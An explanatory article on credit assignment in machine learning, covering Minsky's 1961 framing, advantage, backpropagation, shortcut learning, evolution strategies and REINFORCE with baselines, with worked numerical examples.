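# Credit assignment and reward functions in machine learning

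## What credit assignment and reward functions are

Credit assignment, in machine learning, is the problem of working out which parts of a system were responsible for a result. A chess program makes dozens of moves in a game, and if it runs on a neural network, each move depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. The training process has to use a single result, whether the program won, to change particular moves and weights. A reward function is the rule that turns this result into a number, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Training aims to increase that number, and credit assignment determines which moves and weights it changes to do so.

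Both ideas belong mostly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things out and learns from a score.

### A score is not a correction

Supervised learning, the more familiar branch, uses examples labeled with the right answer. Suppose a network processes a photograph labeled "cat" and assigns a 70% probability to "dog". A formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the label. The loss also shows which way to correct the output, in this case by lowering the probability of "dog" and raising that of "cat".

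A reward doesn't indicate how a system's output should change. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2019) explains that an error measures the mismatch between what a system put out and what it should have put out, while a reward evaluates what the system did and need not be based on knowledge of the right action. Barto compares this to a film critic, who can pan a film without any idea of how a better one would have gone, and could even judge it by its effect on another viewer without watching it. Rewards are convenient because an engineer can score whether a robot stayed upright without knowing what any of its motors should have been doing. However, the system has to generate alternatives itself and find out by trial which ones score better. Barto likens this to natural selection and calls it "selectional" learning, in contrast to "instructional" learning, which uses labels.

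Early researchers often confused learning by trial and error with learning from correct answers. Barto cites Widrow and Hoff, who in 1960 described their error-correcting network as a boss improving a worker by trial and error, even though the network was given the right answers to learn from.

Minsky's 1961 paper *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* gives a very simple example of learning from a score. An animal at a fork turns right with probability p. Each time it turns right, a trainer rewards it, and the reward changes p to qp + (1 − q), where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With q = 0.9, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.55 after one reward and 0.595 after two. Minsky pointed out that the trainer only has to detect success and doesn't need to know how to solve problems. Because the animal makes only one choice, that choice gets all the credit. Credit assignment becomes difficult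 when there are two or more choices, because the credit has to be divided among them.

### The basic terms, on a task with three choices

In a simple example, an agent (the system that acts) makes three choices in order. It first takes a key or skips it. It then turns left or right, which has no effect because both ways lead to the same door. Finally, it opens the door or leaves it closed. Only at the end does it receive a reward, which is 1 if it took the key and opened the door, and 0 otherwise. At first, the agent makes each choice by coin flip.

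The agent's **policy** is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In this example, every action has probability 1/2. In most modern systems, a neural network computes the probabilities. An **episode** is one complete attempt, and its **trajectory** is the sequence of situations and actions in it, such as key, left, open. A **reward** is the number the training process gives for a step or a whole episode.

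The **return** is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Designers often count later rewards for less, by multiplying each one by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The key-and-door task has γ = 1, so the return on a successful run is 1 counted from any of the three choices. We therefore can't tell the useful choices on that run from the idle one by the return alone.

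The **value** of a situation, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that point if it keeps acting as it does now. If the agent chooses each of its three actions by coin flip, there are eight equally likely trajectories. Two of them succeed (key, left, open and key, right, open), so the value at the start is 1/4. Once the agent has the key, success depends only on whether it opens the door, so the value is 1/2. If it skipped the key, the value is 0 whatever it does next.

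An action has an expected return too, written Q(s, a): what the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on with its policy. The **advantage** is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It gives how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. On a successful run the numbers come out like this:

| Choice | Expected return before it | Expected return after it | Advantage |
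| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the key | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Turn left | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Open the door | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The turn gets nothing, as it should. The three advantages add up to 3/4, which is the return of 1 minus the 1/4 that the agent could expect at the start. They have to, because each advantage is the expected return after a choice minus the expected return before it, and in the sum everything between the first figure and the last cancels. The advantages therefore share out the surplus over what the agent could already expect, and not the reward itself. (The sum is this tidy because only the agent's own choices are random. In a game with dice, some of the surplus would be luck.)

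Advantages are calculated the same way for failed runs. If the agent takes the key, turns left and leaves the door shut, the advantages are 1/4, 0 and −1/2, so taking the key still gets positive credit even though the run scored nothing. If the agent skips the key, turns left and opens the door, the advantages are −1/4, 0 and 0, whereas opening the door with the key has an advantage of 1/2.

These numbers are all for the coin-flip policy. If the agent had already learned to open the door every time, the value at the start would be 1/2 and taking the key would have an advantage of 1/2. Advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than what the agent does on average, so opening the door would have an advantage of 0, even though the agent still couldn't get the reward without it.

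After sixty years, researchers still have not settled whether advantage, or any quantity like it, should be called "credit". Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the mathematical nature of credit remains poorly understood. Researchers broadly agree on the informal question of how much an action contributed to an outcome, but they answer it with different formulas, most often action values such as Q. These stand-ins have been good enough to train systems on complex tasks. According to the survey, it remains unclear what distinguishes credit from a general measure of an action's influence.

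With only eight trajectories, we can apply the definition directly by listing them and counting the successes. Minsky put the number of move choices in a full search of chess at about 10¹²⁰, far too many to list, so a real system has to estimate its values from the episodes it plays.

### Actions and weights

The key-and-door calculation is an example of **temporal credit assignment**, which means determining which earlier actions were responsible for a later reward. If a neural network computes the policy, there is also **structural credit assignment**, which means determining which of the network's weights made the agent likely to take the key and which features of the scene those weights responded to. Knowing that taking the key deserves 1/4 isn't enough to determine this. Pignatelli and colleagues treat structural credit assignment as a separate problem and leave it out of their survey.

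Supervised training of an image classifier involves only structural credit assignment, because each output receives its own score immediately. Training a network to play a game from wins and losses also involves temporal credit assignment.

### Where the problem got its name

Marvin Minsky, then at MIT, wrote his 1961 paper as a survey of a very young field. In the original printing, one of the paper's headings is "The Basic Credit-Assignment Problem for Complex Reinforcement Learning Systems". Minsky observed that chess, checkers and program-writing all have a definite test of success, but that each success or failure involves a vast number of internal decisions. If a win involves a million decisions, could each simply get one-millionth of the credit?

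He answered that this was possible in special cases. It worked in some machines of the time because the connections they reinforced were nearly independent of one another, but those machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems. For harder problems, where some decisions govern others, he expected the running times to become "fantastic".

Minsky quoted Allen Newell, who was working on chess programs and doubted that "win, lose, or draw" for a whole game held enough information "to permit any learning at all over available time scales". Newell proposed breaking the problem into goals and subgoals and reinforcing each piece when it succeeded. A single game would then provide many pieces of feedback, including on the rule that proposed a subgoal, the search that produced a tactic, and the guess about the opponent's reply. Minsky fully agreed, and wrote that designers would have to define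 success "in some rich local sense" for complex problems, and that training on a graded series of problems could also help. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already got a learning signal from every move. Minsky complained that many people working on neural networks did not feel the urgency of the matter.

### Friedberg's program-writing machine

His main example was an experiment that failed. In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, soon to be a second-year medical student at Harvard, used an IBM 704 to test whether a computer could learn to write its own programs. The 704 simulated a simple imaginary computer called Herman, together with a "teacher" and a "learner", according to the Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*.

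In the procedure Minsky's paper describes, the machine faced a very easy problem, such as computing the AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and storing the result in a particular place. A generator produced a random program of 64 instructions, and the machine ran it and recorded whether it succeeded. Each success raised the chance that each of the program's instructions would appear again in the same location. The machine was therefore searching for a good instruction for each location more or less independently.

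Friedberg's learning machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. "I am not satisfied by the way it came about," Friedberg told the Crimson. He said he was as close to his final goal as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

Friedberg's learning program did worse than random guessing, partly because of what Minsky called the "mesa phenomenon". A small change to a program usually leaves its performance exactly as it was and occasionally changes it a great deal, so the landscape of scores consists mostly of flat regions, or mesas. Friedberg's learner changed one instruction at a time, so it spent its trials on near-copies of the same failed program, while random guessing would have tried a very different program each time.

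In a follow-up, *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North changed the generator and the scoring, and gave the machine some useful instructions to start from. These changes improved its performance, but it still did slightly worse than chance. The researchers also ran versions without the scoring mechanism, which generally did worse, and concluded that grading individual instructions can help a machine learn.

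Minsky rejected the conclusion. He argued that every one of the improvements could have worked just by making the search take bigger and more random steps, which would bring it closer to chance without any learning. He wanted to see results better than chance before discussing the matter further. He thought the problem was credit assignment. In his view, credit for a working program can only go to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines, and since those groups sit inside larger groups, rewarding single instructions should not be expected to work well. The 1959 paper's real success came from splitting problems into parts and taking the parts in order of difficulty, and Minsky noted that this demonstration used no reinforcement.

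These results favor Minsky's side of the argument. The comparison with unscored machines suggests that the scores had some effect, but guessing beat both the scored and unscored machines. Rewarding small pieces separately can still work well enough in simpler tasks like the key-and-door task, where one coin-flip attempt in four succeeds and, averaged over many attempts, both the key and the door are clearly worth choosing. In Friedberg's task, a random program succeeds much less often, and the usefulness of one instruction depends more on the others around it. For example, an instruction that copies a bit to a new location is useless unless a later one reads it from there.

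### Narrow systems, and evidence from systems that are not narrow

Samuel's checkers player and Friedberg's machine were both narrow AI systems, which designers train to do one kind of task, such as playing a game or controlling a machine. Most classic work on credit assignment concerns narrow systems.

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, which are not narrow because they do many kinds of task. But developers train them with the same methods, and the same definitions apply. The policy is the model, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), an episode is one complete answer, and the reward is often a single number for whether the final result was right. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same definition of advantage, Q minus V, and counts 56 methods for assigning credit in language models, drawn from work between January 2024 and July 2026.

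The length of an episode has changed most. According to Zhang, an answer to an easy mathematics problem runs to about 500 tokens, and one to a hard competition problem can pass 30,000. When a model works as an agent, browsing the web or repairing software, an episode takes from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one set-up built on real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. Zhang puts the longest episodes at around a million tokens, the figure Minsky picked for the sake of argument, although some of those tokens are text returned by tools rather than choices the model made.

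## How a network decides which weights and features to change

Nearly all modern networks use **backpropagation** for structural credit assignment. It works backward from the error to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. These values form the gradient. Training then uses gradient descent, which moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the phrase "back-propagating error correction" in 1962, a year after Minsky's paper, but did not know how to implement the method.

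### Backpropagation on two weights

A simple example is a network with one input, x, and two weights in a row. The first weight multiplies x to give a hidden value, h = w₁x, and the second multiplies h to give the output, y = w₂h. With x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, h is 2 and y is 1. The correct output is 2, and the loss is half the squared error, L = ½(y − 2)², which is 0.5.

Backpropagation starts at the output and multiplies its way back:

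1. Output: ∂L/∂y = y − 2 = −1
2. Second weight: ∂L/∂w₂ = −1 × h = **−2**
3. Hidden value: ∂L/∂h = −1 × w₂ = −0.5
4. First weight: ∂L/∂w₁ = −0.5 × x = **−0.5**

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. The weight w₂ gets four times as much credit as w₁ because it multiplies a hidden value of 2, while the effect of any change to w₁ is halved when it is multiplied by w₂. A step of size 0.1 changes w₂ to 0.7 and w₁ to 2.05. The output rises to 1.435 and the loss falls to about 0.16.

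The third line makes the method efficient. If more weights fed into the hidden value, we could compute all their gradients from the same −0.5 without going back to the output. One backward pass therefore gives the gradient for every weight, and it takes about as much computation as running the network a few times. Testing the weights one by one would take a separate run for each, or billions of runs for a large model.

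Backpropagation works without labels as long as it has a number that measures how the objective changes with the output. In reinforcement learning, a method called the policy gradient computes that number from the reward.

### Credit for a nudge is not proof of need

The gradient describes very small changes. For the step above, it implies that the loss will fall by 0.425, but the loss falls by only 0.34 because the slope changes along the way. Training therefore takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

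The gradient also doesn't show whether the network needs a weight. Setting either weight to zero makes the output 0 and raises the loss to 2, so the two are equally necessary even though their gradients differ by a factor of four. Once training has brought the output to 2, both gradients are zero, but setting either weight to zero would still make the output 0.

Researchers who study the insides of trained networks also need to find out which components matter. They can replace each component's activity and measure how the output changes, but this is slow, so many estimate the effect from gradients instead, a shortcut called attribution patching. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared these estimates with the measured effects in five training runs of a small language model. The correlation ranged from −0.63 to +0.59 and was negative in three of the five. Near the end of training, the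 gradient is small and mostly noise. Adding up gradients along the path from a component's real value to its replacement gave accurate estimates. In a robot-control model called π0.5, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.089, which was not significantly different from zero, and concluded that the shortcut's reliability varies from model to model.

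Redundancy also complicates credit assignment. *reward-lens* (2026) studied networks that score text by how much people would like it, and measured direct contributions to the score instead of gradients. Some late layers contributed the most, but replacing their activity had almost no effect because parallel paths compensated.

### Why credit fades or explodes in deep networks

In the two-weight network, the credit for w₁ passed through w₂, which halved it. Each additional layer multiplies the credit by another factor. Over 50 layers, factors of 0.9 leave only 0.5% of the credit, while factors of 1.1 increase it 117-fold. When the credit shrinks this much, the early layers hardly learn, and when it grows this much, the weights change erratically and training can fail.

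Early networks made fading worse by passing signals through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than 1/4. Ten layers of it shrink the credit to less than a millionth of its original size, unless large weights offset the shrinkage. Designers fixed much of this by switching to the ReLU, which passes positive inputs through unchanged, so its slope for them is 1. They also chose starting weights that keep signals about the same size from layer to layer.

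Another fix was the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output. In the notation of *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a layer that computes F on its input x passes x + F(x) to the next layer. The slope is then 1 + F′, and the 1 lets credit pass directly back to the early layers even when F′ is tiny.

Designers can still lose that route when they change the residual path. A newer design, Hyper-Connections, replaced the single path with several parallel streams that the network learns to mix. *mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that this caused severe instability in training. To fix this, it required the numbers in the mixing matrix to be nonnegative, with every row and column adding up to 1, so that mixing only averages the streams, however many layers are stacked. Even so, *Motif 3* (2026), which describes a large model, reported that a different set of factors in this design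 could exceed 1 and amplify the forward signal layer after layer. The model's developers lowered the scale of those factors from 2 to 1 during training.

### How an accidental cue takes the credit

Backpropagation gives credit to whatever lowers the loss on the training examples, whether or not it is relevant to the task. For example, a model might add up two cues, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. The true cue has size 1, the accidental cue has size 3, and the target is 1.

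The first output is 0, so the error is −1. Each weight's gradient is the error times the size of its cue, which gives −1 for the true cue and −3 for the accidental one. One step of size 0.1 sets the weights to 0.1 and 0.3. The output is now 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1, and 90% of it comes from the accidental cue. This output matches the target, so the error is zero and the true cue gets no more credit. If the true cue later appears alone, the model outputs 0.1.

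More varied data solves the problem here. Suppose the training set also contains an example with only the true cue and a target of 1. The model gets that example wrong, so there is an error again, and all the credit for it goes to the true cue. If training alternates between the two examples, the true cue's weight approaches 1 and the other cue's weight approaches 0.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the name "shortcuts" to rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In one demonstration, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the locations and ignored the shapes, so its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the objects. They also describe image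 classifiers that fail to recognize a cow on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token on the scan. Agents that learn from reward can pick up the wrong goal in a similar way.

Most classifiers use a loss called cross-entropy, under which the error can get very small but never quite reaches zero. A photo that the network labels correctly with 99% confidence because of the grass produces one-fiftieth of the error signal it produced at 50%. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", because common features starve rarer ones of gradient.

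Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved that in a simplified network with two coupled features, strengthening the stronger one reduces how much the trained network responds to the weaker one. They also trained a real network on points in a plane. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the two classes, the network almost entirely stopped using the vertical axis. Neither longer training nor several standard remedies for overfitting helped, but penalizing large outputs did, because it kept the easy feature from becoming so dominant. They pointed out that this starvation of weaker features can also be useful, because it prevents overfitting if the dominant feature still works on new data.

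How long a network relies mainly on a shortcut depends partly on how many training examples contradict it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs agree, while a third input matches the label in almost every example. They proved that the network learns the third input first. When exceptions are rare enough, it ends up classifying almost all examples correctly when the shortcut holds and almost all incorrectly when it fails, even with enough data to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut. They also found preliminary evidence that when exceptions make up a fixed share of the examples, the network eventually learns the real rule while keeping the shortcut.

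### What experiments with planted and real shortcuts found

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the reliability of a shortcut by laying a texture over small photographs from ten classes and controlling how often the texture matched the class. They trained two kinds of network, then tested them on images where the object and the texture matched different classes. They then trained the networks further on data in which the texture reliably matched the class, and tested them again.

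| Texture matched the class in training | Network chose the object | Network chose the texture | Chose the object after one more pass through shortcut-rich data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Even a texture that was wrong half the time controlled most of the answers. The results in the last column are perhaps more worrying, because one pass through the new data wiped out most of the benefit of the earlier training, and after 48 passes every network followed the texture completely. Degrading the images didn't help as long as the texture still predicted the class. The direction of the effect is clear, but the percentages won't carry over to other systems because the textures were planted and the classifiers were fairly weak.

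Shortcuts can occur in medical data without anyone planting them. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied scanners that image tissue with laser pulses and ultrasound. Networks could perfectly identify which of two scanners of the same model had produced an image, even after the researchers had corrected the visible differences. The team then trained networks to detect artery disease and varied how closely the disease was linked to the scanner in the training data. With no link, the networks did about equally well on both scanners. The performance gap between the scanners grew as the link got stronger. At the maximum, where nothing in the training data counted against using the scanner, the networks predicted disease from the scanner alone.

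One remedy is to create the missing counterexamples. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to healthy chest X-rays. This also shifted the predictions for other diseases in all the diagnostic models they tested. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for hernia. Some of the shift may have been justified, since the generator often enlarged the heart even when the prompt didn't call for it. Training on a mix of real and edited images improved a standard measure of accuracy by 3–19% on the internal tests. However, each edited image gained only one disease, and training on them introduced a new, weaker shortcut in which the model tended to underpredict a disease when another was present.

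### Credit without backpropagation

A network can also learn without any gradient calculation. In an **evolution strategy**, the training program makes many copies of the network, nudges all the weights of each copy at random, and scores the copies. The earliest version, from the 1960s, compared one parent with one altered copy and kept the better one. Modern versions combine all the nudges:

new weights = old weights + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

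Here N is the number of copies, ε is the random nudge given to a copy, Z is the number of standard deviations that copy scored above or below the average, and α is the step size. The update adds nudges that scored above average and subtracts those that scored below it.

The two-weight network shows how this can go wrong. If one copy has w₁ raised by 0.1 and w₂ lowered by 0.1, its output falls from 1 to 0.84. A second copy with the opposite changes outputs 1.14. The second is closer to the target of 2, so the update raises w₂ and lowers w₁, even though backpropagation showed that both should go up. Each copy gets a single score for all its changes together, so the effect of changing w₂ is wrongly attributed to w₁ as well. (Friedberg's machine had the same difficulty with its 64 instructions.) Over many random changes, these errors average out.

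A network with more weights has more random effects to average out. If it has d weights, one direction is the gradient and the other d − 1 are irrelevant to first order. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that in an idealized case, the useful part of the update has length α and the irrelevant part has length α√((d − 1)/N), where N is the number of copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the irrelevant part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. Making them equal would take about 7 billion copies.

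### Fine-tuning language models with random nudges

Despite those numbers, the method can work for large language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used only 30 copies to fine-tune all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression reaching a target number. Averaged over seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points. Two standard reinforcement learning methods that use backpropagation, PPO and GRPO, raised it by 17.9 and about 21 points with the same number of evaluations. Evolution strategies raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither PPO nor GRPO got it above 0.5%.

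Evolution strategies had a smaller advantage over GRPO in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), which compared the two methods on four tasks. Evolution strategies led by 1.5 to 5.2 points after 300 steps, but after 100 steps they scored 68.1% on chemistry questions, against 74.9% for GRPO.

When Hoy and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model on the four tasks in turn, evolution strategies moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. Almost all of that distance came from a random walk. A pure random walk of T steps should cover a distance of α√(dT/N). For their settings, that is about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0.

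A model that has already had extensive training can tolerate large random changes to its weights, probably because most directions of change hardly affect its performance. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites work showing that a few directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning, and that a model could learn mathematical reasoning tasks by changing just 13 parameters.

Dailey and colleagues found that for long stretches of training, all 30 nudged copies scored worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. Nudges of that size nearly always lower the score, but the copies whose scores drop less still show which directions are better. Averaging keeps that information and cancels much of the noise. Following only the best copy, with its nudge scaled down, also worked, though not as well. Smaller nudges produced more copies that beat the original but slowed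 progress, because the differences in score were hard to distinguish from measurement noise.

Not everyone thinks the plain method is sound. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that it is ineffective and unstable for large language models, since random nudges are almost at right angles to any useful direction and the drift accumulates. Its alternative is to search only among directions already known to lower the loss. "Ineffective" is hard to square with the results above, but the worry about drift has some support. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. (On a test of following instructions, it was evolution strategies that gained and GRPO that lost.)

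The method does save memory, because it only needs to run the model forward, and the score can be anything a program can compute. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used it to reward agreement between a model's answer and its separate statement about whether it knew the answer, which is difficult to break down into errors on individual outputs. Newer versions also need fewer computing resources to generate the nudges. EGGROLL, for example, builds each nudge from much smaller matrices, and Kaya and Hashemi (2026) report in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that this adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance in a network layer 4,096 units wide.

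These results suggest that a system can learn from a reward with very crude structural credit, as long as the system averages enough of that credit and most mistakes are harmless. Large language models meet the second condition largely because they were first trained with backpropagation. The evidence for learning from scratch this way comes from much smaller networks, including game-playing systems and a 60,000-weight handwritten-digit classifier that Dailey and colleagues trained with 16 copies. Narrow systems of that size can learn without backpropagation, though backpropagation is usually more efficient.

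## How rewarded actions become more likely

An evolution strategy tries random changes to the weights. Most reinforcement learning instead tries random actions, and training makes each one more or less likely depending on the return. The basic rule for this is REINFORCE. In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, Williams (1992) proved that REINFORCE's average update points in a direction that raises the expected reward.

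### The REINFORCE rule

The rule has four steps:

1. The agent plays one episode, choosing each action at random according to its probability.
2. The training program records the return, R.
3. For each action taken, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the logarithm of that action's probability.
4. It multiplies this gradient by R and by a small step size, α, and adds the result to the weights.

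For a single action a, this gives:

change in weights = α × R × ∇log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability of the action under the policy, and ∇ stands for the gradient.

The logarithm comes from a short derivation. The expected return, J, is the sum over all actions of π(a)R(a), and its gradient is the sum of R(a)∇π(a). The agent can't calculate this sum, because it would need the return of every action and it has only seen the return of one. However, the slope of a logarithm is ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), so we can replace ∇π(a) with π(a)∇log π(a):

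∇J = Σ π(a) × R(a)∇log π(a)

Each term now contains the probability of the action, so the sum is an average over the actions the agent takes. An estimate of the gradient from one sampled action is therefore right on average.

In the key-and-door task, suppose a single score θ controls whether the agent takes the key, with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The gradient of the chosen action's log-probability is 1 − p if the agent takes the key and −p if it skips it. At θ = 0, the agent takes the key 50% of the time. If it takes the key and the run succeeds, earning a reward of 1, a step size of 0.1 raises θ by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability of taking the key then rises to about 51.2%, and the probability of skipping it falls to about 48.8%.

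A classifier would get the same correction, 1 − p, if someone had labeled this situation "take the key". REINFORCE treats each action taken as if it were the right answer and multiplies the correction by the return. Backpropagation can then carry the correction to the rest of the network. Williams also studied networks in which every unit acted at random. Each unit's update then relied only on the correlation between its own actions and the reward, not on how the units were connected.

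### Why the agent needs no model of its environment

In an episode with several steps, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for what happens next. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on the network's weights, so their gradient is zero and only the log-probabilities of the agent's actions contribute to the gradient.

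The agent can therefore learn a game without knowing its rules. The reward function also doesn't need to be differentiable. Ordinary backpropagation would have to calculate how the reward changes when the action changes slightly, but a choice such as whether to open a door can't change slightly. REINFORCE instead adjusts the probability of opening the door, which can vary smoothly.

### Baselines

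With rewards of 1 and 0, the rule as it stands learns nothing from a failed run, because it multiplies the gradient by zero. With rewards of 11 and 10, it pushes up whatever the agent does. The better action gets a slightly larger push and gains on average, but any single update can favor the worse one. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, b:

change in weights = α × (R − b) × ∇log π(a)

Results above the baseline now make an action more likely, and results below it make the action less likely.

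Subtracting b doesn't change the average update, because the average of ∇log π(a) over the agent's actions is 0. That average is the sum of π(a)∇log π(a), which equals the sum of ∇π(a). The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. In the coin-flip case, the gradient is +½ half the time and −½ the other half, so any constant multiple of it averages 0. This holds as long as b doesn't depend on which action the agent picked.

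The baseline still affects learning. Williams noted that if rewards are always positive and the baseline b is 0, learning resembles a random walk that leans toward the better action but can end at the worse one. With two actions and b between their rewards, every update makes the better action more likely. For example, if the rewards are 11 and 10 and the baseline is 10.5, the better action gets a credit of +0.5 and the worse one gets −0.5.

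Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, measured how often a bad baseline leads an agent to settle on the worse action. Their agent chose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline was −1, so even the action with no reward got positive credit. They ran the agent 100 times at each of three step sizes. It settled on the unrewarded action in 5% of runs with the smallest step, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest.

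A further experiment compared two equally noisy baselines, one high and one low, on a task with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The agent initially chose the best action only about 0.6% of the time. With the low baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the 0.7 action, because a low baseline commits the agent to whatever it tried first. With the high baseline, which makes the agent try alternatives, all 15 runs reached the best action, although sometimes slowly.

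Textbooks usually justify baselines by the noise they remove. These results suggest that avoiding early commitment also matters, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that it may matter more. Both papers mainly analyze the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so it makes large jumps when the agent tries something rare. Ordinary REINFORCE is less likely to get trapped permanently, and Chung and colleagues proved a convergence result in its favor.

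### What each action gets in the key-and-door task

The agent in the key-and-door task succeeds a quarter of the time when it flips a coin for each choice, so 1/4 is a natural baseline. Every action in a successful run then gets a credit of 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, and every action in a failed run gets −1/4. The advantages calculated earlier give the credit that each action deserved:

| Run | REINFORCE credit for each action | Advantages |
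| --- | --- | --- |
| Key, left, open | 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 | 1/4, 0, 1/2 |
| Key, left, closed | −1/4, −1/4, −1/4 | 1/4, 0, −1/2 |
| Skip, left, open | −1/4, −1/4, −1/4 | −1/4, 0, 0 |

The credit from a single run is often wrong. In the second row, taking the key was a good choice, but it gets negative credit because the run failed. Over many runs, half of those in which the agent takes the key succeed, so the average credit for taking it is ½ × 3/4 − ½ × 1/4 = 1/4, which equals the advantage of taking the key.

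Once the agent has the key, opening the door always gets a credit of 3/4 and leaving it closed always gets −1/4, whereas the advantages are 1/2 and −1/2. Both credits are too high by 1/4, because the agent's expected reward with the key is already above the baseline of 1/4. This doesn't affect the average update, which depends only on the difference between the two actions, and that difference is 1 for both the credits and the advantages.

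The turn has no effect on success, so a left turn gets a credit of 3/4 a quarter of the time and −1/4 the rest of the time. The average is zero, but the standard deviation is √(¼ × 9/16 + ¾ × 1/16), or about 0.43, which is larger than the correct credit for taking the key, 1/4. The agent would need about 300 left turns to reduce the typical error in their average credit to 0.025, a tenth of the key's credit.

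### How the noise grows with the number of actions

If the agent had to make 100 pointless turns instead of one, it would still succeed a quarter of the time, and each turn's credit would still have a standard deviation of 0.43. But each episode would give the network's weights 100 random pushes, while the useful push from the key and the door would be no larger than before. Because the random pushes are uncorrelated, their sum would have 100 times the variance and typically be 10 times as large. The agent would need 100 times as many episodes to average out this noise to the same level.

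Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of the policy gradient grows nearly in proportion to the number of time steps. An evolution strategy randomizes the weights once per episode rather than at every step, so this part of the noise doesn't depend on episode length. Evolution strategies may therefore do better when episodes are long and actions have lasting effects.

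Some of the noise is easy to remove. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so the training program can give each action credit only for the rewards that follow. Williams sketched this idea for tasks with a reward at every step, but it doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end. Discounting later rewards also reduces the noise, although it biases the result against actions with long-lasting effects. Using a learned estimate of each situation's value can reduce the noise too, but it may introduce a different bias.

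Without such help, learning can be very slow. Williams reported that REINFORCE was "generally very slow even when it succeeds", and that the version for whole episodes was especially slow because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past actions.

### Why rare actions learn slowly

Most policies that choose from a list of actions use a softmax. The network gives each action a score, and the action's probability is e raised to that score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all actions. If p is an action's probability, REINFORCE changes its score in two ways:

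- When the agent takes the action, its score changes by α(R − b)(1 − p).
- When the agent takes a different action, its score changes by −α(R − b)p.

If we weight each case by how often it happens, the baseline cancels and the average change is:

average change in score = α × p × advantage

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point shapes its later training, derives the same formula. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also derives it.

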